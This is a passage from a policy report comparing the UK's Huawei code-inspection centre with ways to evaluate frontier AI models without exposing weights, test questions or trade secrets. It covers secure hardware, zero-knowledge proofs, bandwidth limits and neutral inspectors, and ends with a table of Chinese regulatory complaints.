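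During 2020 Huawei fixed all the flaws the centre reported to it, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, 2021). The reviewers were also still trying to confirm that the code they read matched the products in British networks, which they could do easily for eight product versions Huawei supplied that year. An agreement to show source code can therefore take many years to provide the assurance a government wants.

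Huawei does not appear to have publicly alleged that it lost technology through the centre. In 2013 it welcomed Darroch's description of the centre as a model for cooperation between government and industry (SecurityWeek). Huawei's executive on the board agreed to the annual reports of 2019 and 2021. This is limited evidence, because Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain and so had reason to avoid a dispute, as foreign companies in China do. But Huawei had better protection than those companies. The inspectors were its own employees, a competitor could not join them as an outside expert, and Britain had no large manufacturer of mobile network equipment that could have used its designs.

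The arrangement gave Huawei less protection against British intelligence. In 2013, networks in 140 countries used Huawei equipment, so a flaw the centre found could have helped GCHQ spy abroad. There is no public evidence that this happened, but outsiders could not check whether the reviewers told Huawei about every flaw. Critics of the Chinese code reviews had raised the same problem.

Britain inspected Huawei's products, but in July 2020, after new American sanctions made some of them harder to assess, the government decided to remove the company from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The government published no annual report on the inspections for nearly two years after the 2021 edition, although the inspection centre was still operating (City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*).

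An AI developer might accept a centre like this, but it would have to work much faster, because AI developers release several models a year. The one in Banbury aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, and a new employee typically waited six months for clearance.

### Ways to inspect a model without taking its secrets

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer inspectors to work at the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's computers and staff can watch the inspectors. But inspectors can remember what they read, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell also expect governments to resist foreign inspectors because they fear espionage and see such visits as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The researchers base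 this prediction on espionage in general rather than on China's treatment of foreign companies.

If the inspector works remotely, the developer can limit the speed of the connection. At 10 megabits per second, copying the one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does much less to prevent distillation, because a million answers of about a kilobyte each would get through in 13 minutes.

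Secure hardware could keep each side's information from the other. In a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer processes data that even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer loads the weights, the inspector loads the tests, and both receive only the agreed results. Bucknall and colleagues stress that inspectors also have information to protect. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and a government may not want to send classified questions about cyberattacks to a private company.

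Tlaie and Farrell considered this hardware the most promising way to protect the inputs, but in March 2025 they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from the computer's power use or the time each calculation takes. Both governments would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult for China if the chip is American.

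A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. It lets a developer prove a statement about a model mathematically without showing the model itself, for example that it refused 99 percent of an agreed set of dangerous requests. Researchers have tried this on machine learning models, but Tlaie and Farrell thought it was not yet clear whether it would work on the most advanced ones. They thought another method, which runs tests on encrypted weights, was far from ready.

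Even if these methods become practical, an inspector can use them to answer only the questions both sides chose beforehand. An inspector who sees a strange result cannot follow it up, and a developer that knows the questions can prepare the model for them. The inspector also has to know that the developer will release the same model that was inspected. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file, can help because almost any change to the file produces a different code.

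Neutral inspectors could reduce the risk of a government passing secrets to its own companies. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities accredit independent evaluators until an international regulator exists. But China may not see an evaluator accredited by the United States as neutral, or vice versa. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules help if a court will enforce them, but they help less against an intelligence service that doesn't reveal what it learns.

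Companies often volunteer for outside tests, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats this as a sign that the benefits may outweigh the risks. However, a company that volunteers can choose its tester and refuse a request, which a foreign regulator may not allow.

### Which complaints in China these designs could have prevented

The table below matches some of the main complaints about China with the design that would have helped most.

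| Complaint | Most useful design | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A safety file had to state exact temperatures and pressures | A check that reveals only whether the equipment stays within safe limits | The authority has to accept the limits as sufficient |
| A rival's vice president sat on an expert panel | A neutral inspector | The authority may control who counts as neutral |
| Suppliers to banks had to file source code | Reading the code on the supplier's premises | Readers can remember flaws |
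| Code reviewers had links to an intelligence service | Secure hardware that returns only agreed results | The results may themselves reveal flaws |
| Companies had to report new software flaws within two days | None | The rule requires the dangerous information itself |
| Car makers had to put control technology into a joint venture | None | The business partner receives the technology without any review |

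The designs would have worked best where a reviewer had a real question but asked for more information than necessary. For example, a neutral engineer could have confirmed that the chemical equipment was safe without giving the agency the exact settings. The Phase One agreement's limits on what officials may request serve the same purpose.

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware would have done much less to stop an official who used the review as a pretext for obtaining trade secrets. USTR's 2018 findings relied heavily on demands that officials made orally and could enforce by delaying an approval. An official who wants a company's training methods can reject a zero-knowledge proof as inadequate, or accept it and ask for the documents in a separate meeting. Secure hardware cannot prevent this, because the company itself would be handing over the secret to get its licence.
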